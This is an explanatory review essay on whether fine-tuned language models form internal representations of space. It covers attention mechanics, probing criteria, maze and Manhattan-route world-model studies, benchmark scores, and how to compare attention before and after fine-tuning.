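# Do fine-tuned language models form internal representations of space? Testing the claim with attention analysis and probing

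## What is meant by an internal spatial representation

An internal spatial representation is a pattern in a model's internal numbers that varies systematically with position, direction or layout. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, but people also use such models on spatial problems, such as finding a way through a maze or rotating a shape drawn in keyboard characters. Models often do better on these problems after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples or rewards. Fine-tuning may produce a spatial representation, or it may only teach the model which text patterns lead to the right answer, and a better score alone is not enough to tell which happened. Researchers have tested this mostly on small models with openly published weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

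Suppose a model receives two drawings, a target and below it the current state, and must name the move that turns the second into the first. Tahmasbi, Majidi and colleagues (2025), in *From Building Blocks to Planning*, fine-tuned a model on drawings of roughly this kind:

```
*##....*
*##....*

*...##.*
*...##.*
```

The model answers "left", which is correct. It may have located both shapes and compared their columns, but it could also have used a simpler rule. In the target, the first star of each row is directly next to a #, so the shape touches the left edge, and any sideways move towards it must go left. A model that has learned to answer "left" whenever the first star of each row in the upper drawing is next to a # gets this item right without representing where the lower shape is.

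A model could score perfectly on spatial tasks without having an internal representation of space. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a programmer could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. To tell the two cases apart, we have to examine what the model computes between the prompt and the answer.

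### Tokens, layers and attention

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Each token gets a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step. A hidden state is the list for one token at one layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as repeated addition, in which each layer computes an update and adds it to the token's list. The running total across layers is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix to get one score for each entry in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

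Each layer has a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's hidden state separately, and an attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. A star in one row can therefore affect the hidden state of a # in another row only through attention.

An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer. In the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced, the head computes three shorter lists from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of each available token, entry by entry, and sums the products. It divides each sum by √d, where d is the length of a key, because long lists tend to give large sums and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large sums slow learning. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each result and divides each by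 their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are the attention weights. Each is the share of a token's update in that head that comes from one earlier token or from the token itself.

Here is the whole calculation for three tokens, where the model is updating the last one, "Answer", whose query is (2, 1, 0, 0):

| Token | Key | Query × key, summed | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value |
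|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| \* | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| Answer | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives about (6.7, 2.4). Another matrix turns this into a vector with as many numbers as a hidden state, and the model adds that vector to the running total for "Answer". The other heads in the layer do the same with their own matrices.

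In language models of this type, the hidden state of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The target comes first in the prompt above, so the hidden states of its tokens cannot contain information about the lower drawing. If the model compares the two shapes, the comparison can appear only in the hidden states of later tokens, and a researcher who examines the wrong token will miss it.

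### How a grid becomes a string

Query-key products alone do not depend on word order, so a model needs separate information about each token's position. Most current models use rotary encodings, which make the product depend on the distance between two tokens along the string. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) studies text drawings because a drawing has two dimensions and the string has only one.

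If every character were one token, each row of the drawing above would take nine tokens: a star, six cells, a star and a line break. The cell to the right of a # would come one token later, and the cell below it nine tokens later. On a map twenty cells wide, the cell below would come 23 tokens later. The distance to the cell below therefore depends on the width of the map, while the distance to the cell on the right is fixed. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, argue that rotary encodings suit fixed distances but are awkward for distances that depend on the length of the input.

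Real tokenizers are less regular than that. *Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined how OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 splits a grid of dots. With spaces between the dots, each dot and the space after it form one token. Without spaces, up to 32 dots merge into a single token, but shorter runs often split in two, so a column number no longer corresponds to a count of tokens. Oddly, the models were better at identifying which quadrant of the grid held an X without the spaces, even though the layout was the same. In a word-search task, the same group found that models located words most often when the letters ran left to right along a row and least often when they ran vertically. We would expect this if it is easier for a model to follow the string in order than to connect letters in different rows, though these models date from 2024 and early 2025 and newer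 ones may differ.

### What fine-tuning changes

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how models are usually trained. Pretraining on a large body of unlabelled text produces a base model, and further training on example answers and human feedback turns it into an assistant. Studies of spatial fine-tuning usually start with a model that has been through both stages. The backbone model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, so it may already have had a lot of other fine-tuning.

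Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with target answers. It adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. For the drawings above, the target answer is "left".

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a rule scores them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes rules that match answers, run the model's code, or check format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58. Training makes answers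 with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

Neither training method rewards a model for representing position internally. The edge rule and a real comparison of columns earn the same reward on every item where they give the same answer. Whether training favours one over the other depends on how many items they give different answers to, and on which is easier to learn starting from the backbone.

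Many of these studies train only a small addition to the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed one such method, LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W₀ + BA. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and a thickness ("rank") of 8, B and A together hold 16,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the backbone, and subtracting BA afterward restores it, which is convenient for before-and-after comparisons. The size of the addition is a poor guide to how far the hidden states moved, because even a small addition acts on every token in every layer that has one.

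### Five questions in one claim

"The model represents space" can mean at least five things, and a study that supports one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

1. Can position be decoded from the hidden states?
2. Does the decoding beat what the prompt's words already give away?
3. Is the pattern ordered like space, with neighbours near each other and opposite directions opposed?
4. Does the model use the pattern to produce its answers?
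5. Does the pattern hold across formats and tasks?

Researchers usually decode a variable, such as a column number, from hidden states with a linear probe, a linear formula fitted after training to predict that variable. Some definitions, such as the one in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), require only that a suitable probe exists for a model to count as having learned a world representation. Li and colleagues start from the same idea. Their scheme has four parts: a world (here, the places of the shapes), a text that describes it, hidden states that the model computes from the text, and an output. The hidden states contain a "world model" if some simple function maps them to a simplified description of the world, such as a row and a column. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the description itself, and its success would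 then tell us little about the model.

Li and colleagues add that such a world model counts as learned only if no comparably simple function can read the same description straight from the input. In the drawing above, for example, counting the dots before the first # in a row gives the shape's column, with no need for a neural network. A probe therefore has to beat a text baseline, which is a prediction made from the words of the prompt alone, without the model's hidden states. Even raw statistics about which words occur together contain a rough linear picture of geography, so Li and colleagues are cautious about a well-known finding by Gurnee and Tegmark, who decoded the locations of real places from language models. They think more work is needed to show that the models learned the map rather than inherited it from the data.

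A probe can also succeed by detecting the model's answer. A model about to print "left" must encode "left" in some form in its last layers, and a probe can find it there even if the model has no internal map.

Successful decoding doesn't imply spatial order either. A model could give each of 25 cells its own direction in the hidden state, at right angles to all the others. A linear probe fitted on all 25 could then read off the column perfectly, even though the cells' representations would all be equally far apart. The maze models in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) started this way, with one token per cell and no information about the grid's layout in the tokens. After training, the distance between two cells' embeddings tracked their distance on the grid, but only over short distances.

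The best-known case of board-like order is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from sequences of moves and never saw a board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, took the directions that linear probes use for the 64 squares, flattened them to two dimensions, and found rows and columns arranged much as on the real board. They also report that the original Othello researchers had seen some board structure, though weaker and more jumbled, even with probes trained on random projections of the moves. Part of the order may therefore come from the probing method.

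A model's internal state can contain a readable, well-ordered pattern that the model doesn't use. Li and colleagues describe a network whose hidden state has two parts, where one part contains a world model but the later layers use only the other. To test whether a model uses a pattern, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change part of the model's internal state while it runs and observe whether the output changes. In Othello-GPT, changing the internal record of a disc led the model to produce moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one.

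The list runs roughly from weaker to stronger claims, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. Beckmann and Queloz observe that an ordinary computer program would store neighbouring squares at unrelated memory addresses and calculate which squares are neighbours. A language model could do the same, and would then use positions whose internal representations have no spatial order.

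As for breadth, a model may represent positions in drawings made of # characters but have nothing comparable for a sentence such as "the box is two steps west of the door". Li and colleagues call a world model that works only for some inputs "local", and speculate that general-purpose systems may have no other kind. If they are right, a representation that fails to transfer from drawings to sentences would limit the claim without refuting it.

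### Two views of what training produces

Some researchers expect models to learn what *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original Othello-GPT paper, calls "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process behind the text. An advantage of this view is its simplicity, since models are trained only to predict the next token, and counting which tokens follow which makes that possible to some extent. *Exploring the Learning Capabilities of Language Models using LEVERWORLDS* (2024) cites work by Vafa and colleagues in which models predicted with high accuracy even though the world models recovered from them were inconsistent.

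Recent copying experiments by Wen and colleagues support this view. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed to repeat a substantial fraction of strings that fitted easily into their input. In strings of 1,000 symbols built from a short repeating block, accuracy fell as more of the repeats were exact. One would expect this from a model that finds a similar stretch of text and continues from there without keeping track of its place. Fine-tuning another model, Qwen3-8B, on copying did not remove the failure. But when Wen and colleagues gave small transformers a row and column number for every token and trained them to copy, one-layer models copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times their training length. So the shortcut seems to come largely from how models encode position, and prediction alone does not make it inevitable.

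The opposing view holds that good enough prediction pushes a model towards representing whatever generates the text. Moves in Othello depend on the board, so tracking the board helps a network predict legal moves. Beckmann and Queloz argue that we can infer little from the training objective about how a model meets it. In their clearest example, which is not spatial, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, and analysis showed that it had come to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. This happened only when training also penalised large weights, so the pressure towards a general solution came partly from that penalty. The spatial evidence is harder to interpret.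 *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reviews it and concludes that the tasks have mostly been too complex to show which statistics of the training data give rise to the geometry.

A single model can fit both descriptions. Othello-GPT relies on its internal board for much of a game but seems to rely on it less in the last moves, when few squares are left and simpler rules may be enough. Li and colleagues expect many networks to combine a partial world model with miscellaneous heuristics. On the drawings, such a model would compare columns when the shapes are in the middle of the map and use the edge rule when the target touches a side. It would partly pass most of the five tests when results are averaged over a test set.

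Even if a model fully passed all of these tests, people would still disagree about whether it understands space, because they disagree about what understanding requires, and experiments can't settle that. Beckmann and Queloz think an internal representation of the state of the world that a model updates and uses is enough for one kind of understanding. They distinguish this from a grasp of general principles, which requires more. Li and colleagues think asking whether a network "understands" its input is likely to cause misunderstandings. They would rather ask whether it contains a world model that meets stated conditions, a question experiments can settle.

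## Testing spatial behaviour before looking inside the model

Looking for an internal map makes most sense when a model does something that a map would help explain. If a fine-tuned model performs at chance on mazes, a probe may still decode positions from its hidden states, but there is no success to explain. If the model succeeds only on items it could solve by following a pattern in the text, a researcher may find positions inside it and wrongly conclude that it used them to answer. Behavioural tests can expose both problems before anyone fits a probe, and they also work on commercial models whose weights are secret.

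A model can score well on some tasks without keeping track of anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

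A falling loss can also be misleading. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on 8,000 solved levels of Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The loss on held-out solutions kept falling during training, but the share of held-out levels the model solved also fell, from 7% to 3%.

### Tests that separate a map from a shortcut

A useful test changes the problem so that the shortcut and the spatial solution give different answers. For example, the edge rule from the previous section answers "left" whenever the target touches the left edge. If both shapes touch that edge and the shape in the lower drawing is one row too low, the rule still gives "left", but comparing positions gives "up". We would learn more from a few dozen items like this than from thousands on which the two methods agree.

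Usually nobody knows the shortcut in advance, so researchers make more general changes:

| Change to the problem | What it should defeat | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| The same maze in another format | Patterns tied to one notation | The new format is harder to read |
| A larger grid than in training | Memorised positions and routes | Longer routes leave more room for slips |
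| A blocked route | A stored route between two places | The detour leads to unfamiliar situations |
| A list of moves with no redrawn board | Reading the position off the prompt | The model miscounts a long list |
| The same question twice | Inconsistent guessing | The model copies its first answer |

Asking a model to track moves without showing it an updated board tests spatial behaviour only if the board has obstacles. On an empty grid, the model can pass by counting, since three steps right and one left always end two columns to the right. On a board with walls, a move into a wall doesn't change the position, so the model has to use the walls' locations to leave that move out of the count. Researchers can make the test harder by never updating the map during a game.

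### Four models on small mazes

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, applied several of these tests to Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. They are a different group from the Li and colleagues of the previous section. They generated 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9, with start and goal in opposite corners, and wrote each maze in two formats. One was an adjacency list of every pair of connected cells, as in "(0,0) <--> (0,1)". The other was a character grid showing the maze row by row, with # for walls and dots for open cells. The models had to give a route as a list of coordinates, either directly or after reasoning step by step.

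These are the percentages correct with no solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | Prompt | 5×5 list | 5×5 grid | 9×9 list | 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Direct | 8 | 34 | 2 | 10 |
| | Step by step | 86 | 34 | 42 | 14 |
| GPT-5-mini | Direct | 32 | 32 | 10 | 10 |
| | Step by step | 30 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | Direct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Step by step | 78 | 26 | 24 | 14 |
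| DeepSeek-Chat | Direct | 14 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| | Step by step | 74 | 30 | 24 | 10 |

When reasoning step by step, Gemini solved 43 of the 50 smallest mazes when they were given as lists but only 17 when they were given as grids. Claude's score on the lists rose from 0 to 39 when the prompt asked it to reason first. Of the four models, all but GPT-5-mini did much better with lists when they reasoned.

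The group also fine-tuned T5, an older and much smaller language model. After training on 5×5 mazes, it solved 81% of new 5×5 mazes but only 9% of 9×9 mazes. The drop is partly a failure to generalise, but it also reflects the greater difficulty of larger mazes, since a copy trained on 9×9 mazes solved only 54% of them.

In the repeated-question test, the models answered four questions about one maze in a single prompt, such as whether one cell is closer along the corridors to a second cell than to a third. The fourth question repeated the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini mostly worked out the answer again, in nearly the same words, while Claude often referred to its earlier analysis. Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that models largely treat each question as a separate problem and do not build up knowledge of the maze.

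The accuracy figures make this hard to accept as evidence about maps. GPT-5-mini, which recalculated, got all four questions right on every 5×5 maze. Claude was equally accurate on the first question and the fourth, which repeated it, at every maze size, as we would expect if it copied its answer. But it was right only 32% to 60% of the time on questions where guessing gives 50%, so the model that reused its work most openly showed the least sign of knowing the maze. Recalculating also doesn't rule out a map, since someone with a good map might look at it again. DeepSeek's results are odd, because its accuracy rose from 50% on the first question to 84% on the fourth.

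A related test asked about distances between the corners and the centre, with the last question designed to benefit from the earlier answers. There was no clear benefit, as accuracy on the last question differed from accuracy on the first two by between −2.4 and +2.6 points. GPT-5-mini fell from nearly perfect on 5×5 to 4% on 9×9, far below what guessing between true and false would give. On 9×9, its explanations for different questions were almost word-for-word identical, and a second model that judged them found no reused information. Blank replies or error messages would produce this pattern, so the 4% probably has little to do with space.

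### What a drop between formats can mean

Li, Zhu and colleagues infer from the gap between lists and grids that the models lack a robust spatial world model. They acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that a model might encode the layout without using it consistently. The inference has two further problems.

The scoring can mark valid routes as wrong. It counted a route as correct only if it exactly matched one reference route, but the mazes contain loops, so several routes can be valid and more than one can be shortest. In a fully open 3×3 grid, six shortest routes join opposite corners, so a perfect solver that chose among them at random would match the reference one time in six. The study's mazes have fewer open passages, so the effect must be smaller there, though the published scores don't show by how much. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that the effect matters, since the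 model compared distances on 5×5 mazes perfectly but matched only about 30% of the reference routes.

The grid scores also vary surprisingly little between models. With step-by-step reasoning, the four models scored between 30% and 86% on 5×5 lists, but between 26% and 34% on 5×5 grids. The scoring could have caused this shared ceiling, for instance if the models counted wall characters as cells in their coordinates and the reference did not.

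Researchers can avoid these problems. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) separates valid routes, shortest valid routes and routes that match the reference. *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) uses mazes with only one route between any two cells. On mazes three to seven cells wide, DeepSeek-V3 solved 70% from a list of open cells and 30% from a character map, while GPT-4o solved 15% and 14%. So performance can differ between formats even when the scoring is fair, though not in every model.

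The other problem is that a new format changes how hard the maze is to read. An adjacency list states which cells connect, whereas a model has to work this out from a character grid. Jiang and colleagues tested reading by asking models to list the open cells in one row. The models were right 92% to 100% of the time, even on 30×30 mazes. But the test used only coordinate lists, so we don't know how well the same models read character maps.

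Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates reading a maze from planning a route through it. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, the same mazes as pictures and as text grids. It solved 14% from pictures and 49% from text. They then fine-tuned only the parts of the model that process images, using questions about what boards contained and where. The training data contained no mazes, but the score on pictures rose to 67%. The language model, which plans the routes, had not changed, so most of the original gap must have come from misreading the pictures. Someone who had seen only the first two scores might have concluded that the model had no map that worked across formats. A tester who compares two text formats could be misled in the same way.

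Failure on whole mazes can also hide partial knowledge. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested solved about 2% of 10×10 mazes in one attempt. When asked about a single junction, they chose the right branch 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. A route in these mazes has about 5.5 junctions, and 0.48 to the power of 5.5 is about 0.02, so independent errors at this rate would be enough to explain the 2% success rate. However, the models chose correctly at only 30% of junctions while writing a full route, so planning a long route added its own difficulties.

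### A street map implied by taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to predict the next turn on routes through Manhattan, so there was a real map for the models to recover. They took the start and end points of taxi rides and generated routes between them on a street graph with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and then compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered, and a third from random walks. Almost every next turn that the models predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes generated by the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

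As the Connect-4 example shows, legal next moves are weak evidence, so Vafa and colleagues designed tests on longer sequences. The compression test considers two taxis that reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other, so a model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both routes. A model allows a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. The distinction test uses pairs of routes that lead to different situations, so some continuations are legal after one route but not the other. The shortest of these form the true boundary between the two situations. The model's boundary consists of the shortest continuations that it allows after one route but not the other.

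Precision is the share of the predicted boundary that is real, and recall is the share of the real boundary that the model predicts. The compression test has no real boundary, so any predicted boundary is an error. A perfect model scores 1 on every measure.

Vafa and colleagues also forced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination.

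| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

Replacing even 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model was much more robust, probably because its training data covered many places that no efficient route visits. With 75% of turns replaced, its share of valid routes fell to 51% when the replacement was always the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

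To draw the map that the random-walk model seemed to follow, Vafa and colleagues collected its routes for 6,400 pairs of places. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route could not be drawn using real ones. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the street map.

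That conclusion looks mistaken for the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's hidden states with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also found the streets between intersections in the hidden states. The model's internal patterns for different intersections overlap, and it went wrong when the pattern for the taxi's true location weakened. The pattern for another intersection could then take over and favour a turn that was legal only there. This happened mostly on long routes while the taxi was still far from its destination, a situation that is rare in the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern during the run, the share of routes with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

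In all 146 compression tests examined, the model's hidden states correctly identified the intersection that the two routes shared, even in the 94 tests that the model failed. The failures came later, as it dealt with difficult continuations. In the two models trained on shortest routes, however, only 13% and 17% of intersections reached the 90% mark, so their poor behaviour did go with a poor map. The behavioural tests picked out the best of the three models, but they couldn't distinguish a bad map from a good map with unreliable tracking of the current position.

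A more accurate internal map doesn't guarantee much better behaviour. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that standard training does little to make transformers compress the past into one consistent state, because attention lets them look up any earlier token. They added a training objective in which the model also predicts its own next hidden state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi models of the same size, one trained with this objective and one without. A probe recovered the correct next intersection for 95% of moves in the model trained with the objective and 82% in the other. Under detours, the two models reached their destinations 78.5% and 77.5% of the time, respectively.

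### Scores in late 2026

The models in the grid-maze study are now old. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, counting a maze as solved if the route was at most three times the shortest length. When the models had to plan the whole route in one reply, GPT-6.1 solved 82% of mazes from text grids and 89% from images, and Gemini solved 99% and 98%. When they received the board again at least every three moves, both solved at least 96% in either format. The large gap between formats has nearly closed for these two models, at least between images and text grids. However, the mazes were small, at most 10×10 including the outer wall, with shortest routes of 2 to 17 moves.

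Gemini correctly reported the player's position after 5 to 20 moves at least 99% of the time, and GPT-6.1 did so 82% to 88% of the time. Sokoban is still harder, and when working from text, GPT-6.1 solved 66% of levels in one reply and Gemini solved 80%. When the models could see the updated board, most of the remaining failures came from a push that made the level impossible to finish. GPT-6.1 also still misreads some maze images. When these had flat colours and no grid lines, it gave the right coordinates for only 43% of marked cells, and adding row and column numbers raised this to 89%.

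Models do worse on bigger or less familiar tasks, though some of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, found that GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 maze images up to 13×13 but only 4 of 10 at 20×20, and three of those four mazes had no route. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), where the model moves one step at a time, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of about 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40%, based on a few runs on a hard set.

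Scores can also depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of interactive grid games with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software. Both runs used the same weights, so the weights cannot explain the difference.

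### Does written reasoning replace an internal map?

Many of the high scores depend on the model writing out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 15% of Rodríguez Salgado's mazes. With a low reasoning setting, it solved 92%, using about 1,100 tokens per solved maze. Claude models, whose reasoning was visible, first copied the picture into rows of text, then tried paths, backtracking when they hit a wall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this even when the prompt told it not to. Rodríguez Salgado thinks all the models search this way. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is indirect, mainly that it solved more mazes when it used more tokens and that long routes caused failures.

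A model's ability to predict the result of even a single move can depend on whether it writes out its reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small text-only model, what one move would do on a Sokoban board. With the same weights, it was right 86% of the time with reasoning and 22% without, compared with 20% for guessing.

One explanation is that the model uses the text it writes as a map. It writes down its position and the cells it has tried, so each new step needs only a small lookup. A probe on the last token of the prompt could then find almost no spatial information, even though the model goes on to solve the maze. Alternatively, writing may help the model build a layout in its hidden states, which it then uses at later tokens. Both explanations predict the same answers and much the same written reasoning.

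A researcher could change one coordinate in the written reasoning and check whether the model's next move fits the new position. If the model continues from the original position, that position must be stored elsewhere, either in its hidden states or earlier in the text. If the model follows the change, it reads its position from the text, but it might still use an internal layout to locate the walls.

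Written reasoning can confound comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and a model may get more answers right simply by writing longer searches. Its maze score would then rise even if its hidden states represented the maze no better than the backbone's did. Testing both models with written reasoning switched off, or with the same limit on its length, would make the comparison less ambiguous.

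## Comparing attention before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change which tokens a model attends to. This change is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can give the model the same prompt before and after training and compare the attention weights for each pair of tokens. If a model trained on drawings attends more to the characters that form the shapes, we might take this as an early sign of a spatial representation. Tahmasbi and colleagues, the Purdue University group whose drawings appeared in the first section, made such a comparison, but not on the model that did well in their planning tests.

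### Two stages of training on drawings

Their backbone was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open chat model with 28 layers. In the first stage, they fine-tuned it on 12,000 examples, each involving a single rotation, translation or scaling of a shape. In the second stage, they froze the fine-tuned model and trained LoRA adapters on top of it with GRPO to teach it to combine up to five changes into a plan. After each action, a program redrew the shape and put the new drawing into the next prompt. For comparison, they trained adapters of the same rank, 64, on the backbone without the first-stage fine-tuning.

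The longest problems need three translations, one rotation and one scaling. On these, each translation earns 0.3, and the rotation and the scaling earn 0.9 each, so the maximum score is 2.7. A wrong action subtracts 0.1, and choosing the same action more than twice subtracts a further 0.2. The scores below exclude the bonus of 2 for finishing the puzzle.

Each model attempted 100 new problems in two versions. In one version, the drawing changed after each action, as in training. In the other, the drawing stayed the same, and the model also received a list of the actions it had already chosen.

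| Model | Reward, updated drawing | Reward, drawing not updated |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| Fine-tuned on single changes only | −0.068 | −0.120 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.626 | −0.216 |
| Both stages | 2.457 | 1.717 |

The two-stage model scored close to the maximum with updated drawings and was the only model to score well without them. The model trained only with reinforcement learning had the same second stage, so the first stage, training on single changes, must have helped.

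The first two rows are harder to interpret. The group calculated that choosing at random among the eight possible actions would earn 0.912 over five steps. On the first step, two of the eight actions earn 0.9, two earn 0.3 and four lose 0.1, which averages 0.25. Both models scored far below the random total, apparently because they kept repeating an action. One published example required a doubling, a quarter turn and three moves. The backbone answered "slight rotation" every time, and so did the fine-tuned-only model on every step but one, where it correctly answered "quarter rotation". A model can therefore be fairly good at recognizing single changes and still score near zero, because the planning test also measures whether it switches actions.

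### Tracking the shape or ticking off a list

The version without updates may not test internal tracking, even though its prompt tells the model to apply the past actions to the original drawing mentally. A model could more easily compare the two original drawings, work out that it needs one doubling, one quarter turn, one step right and two steps down, and then name whichever of these is not yet on the list. It could do this without knowing what the shape looks like halfway through.

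The scoring does not distinguish between these methods because it works like a checklist. The model earns a reward for an action unless it has already used that action as often as the problem requires, so every order of the five actions ends at 2.7. The prompt also includes advice to choose a type of change the model has not tried yet. The empty grids in the previous section had the same weakness, since a model could pass by counting moves.

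The two-stage model also tended to leave out an action. Without updates, its average reward rose from 0.76 after one step to 1.69 after four, but only to 1.72 after five. It tended to choose a scaling and three translations, which together earn 1.8, and then fail to add the rotation. Tahmasbi and colleagues describe this as losing track of earlier actions. But the prompt listed those actions, and rotation was the only type missing from the list, so the model may have either represented the shape poorly or used the list poorly.

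The test would distinguish the two methods if the list included an extra step. For example, if the problem needs one step to the right and the list already contains two, a model that tracks the shape should answer "left" to undo the extra step, while a model that checks off required actions would not be expected to. Failing this test would be evidence against tracking, but not against every kind of spatial representation, because a model has to compare two drawings to find the required actions.

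### From attention weights to one number per layer

To see what the first stage had changed inside the model, the group compared attention in the fine-tuned-only model with attention in the backbone. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model the instructions and the two drawings, and let it write an answer.
2. Add the answer to the end of the prompt and run the whole text through the model once. This reproduces the attention from when the model wrote the answer, because each token depends only on earlier ones.
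3. In each layer, compute the query-key products in every head and average them over the heads.
4. Keep only the rows for the answer tokens, which record how strongly each answer token attends to each part of the prompt.
5. Compare these rows with the backbone's, layer by layer, using KL divergence.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of shares has moved from another. For each item, we divide the new share by the old one, take the natural logarithm and multiply by the new share. The sum over all items is the divergence, in units called nats. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which an answer token shifts its attention from the instructions to the drawings:

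| Part of the prompt | Before | After | After × ln(after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.089 |
| # | 0.20 | 0.32 | +0.150 |
| \* | 0.10 | 0.16 | +0.075 |
| Everything else | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.061 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.075 |

The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, and it has no upper limit. It depends slightly on the direction of the comparison, so swapping before and after gives 0.073 instead of 0.075. It measures only the size of a change, so it would still be 0.075 if the extra attention had gone to commas and full stops.

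If the two models write different answers in step 1, their rows belong to different tokens, and part of the divergence comes from the text rather than the training. Giving both models the same text would avoid this, but it is unclear from the published description whether that was done.

In step 4, the procedure drops the row for the last token of the prompt. A language model chooses each token at the position just before it, so this is the row in which it chooses the first answer token. If the answer is a single token such as "left", the dropped row is the one that matters most. If the answer starts with a formatting tag, as the planning prompts require, the analysis keeps the row in which the model chooses the label, but it also keeps the rows for the tag itself.

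### Averaging before or after the softmax

KL divergence needs positive numbers that add up to 1. Attention weights have this property, but the formula that Tahmasbi and colleagues give for step 3 averages the raw products of queries and keys, without the division by √d or the softmax that turns scores into weights. They must have normalised the scores, but they don't say whether they did so before or after averaging, and the order makes a large difference.

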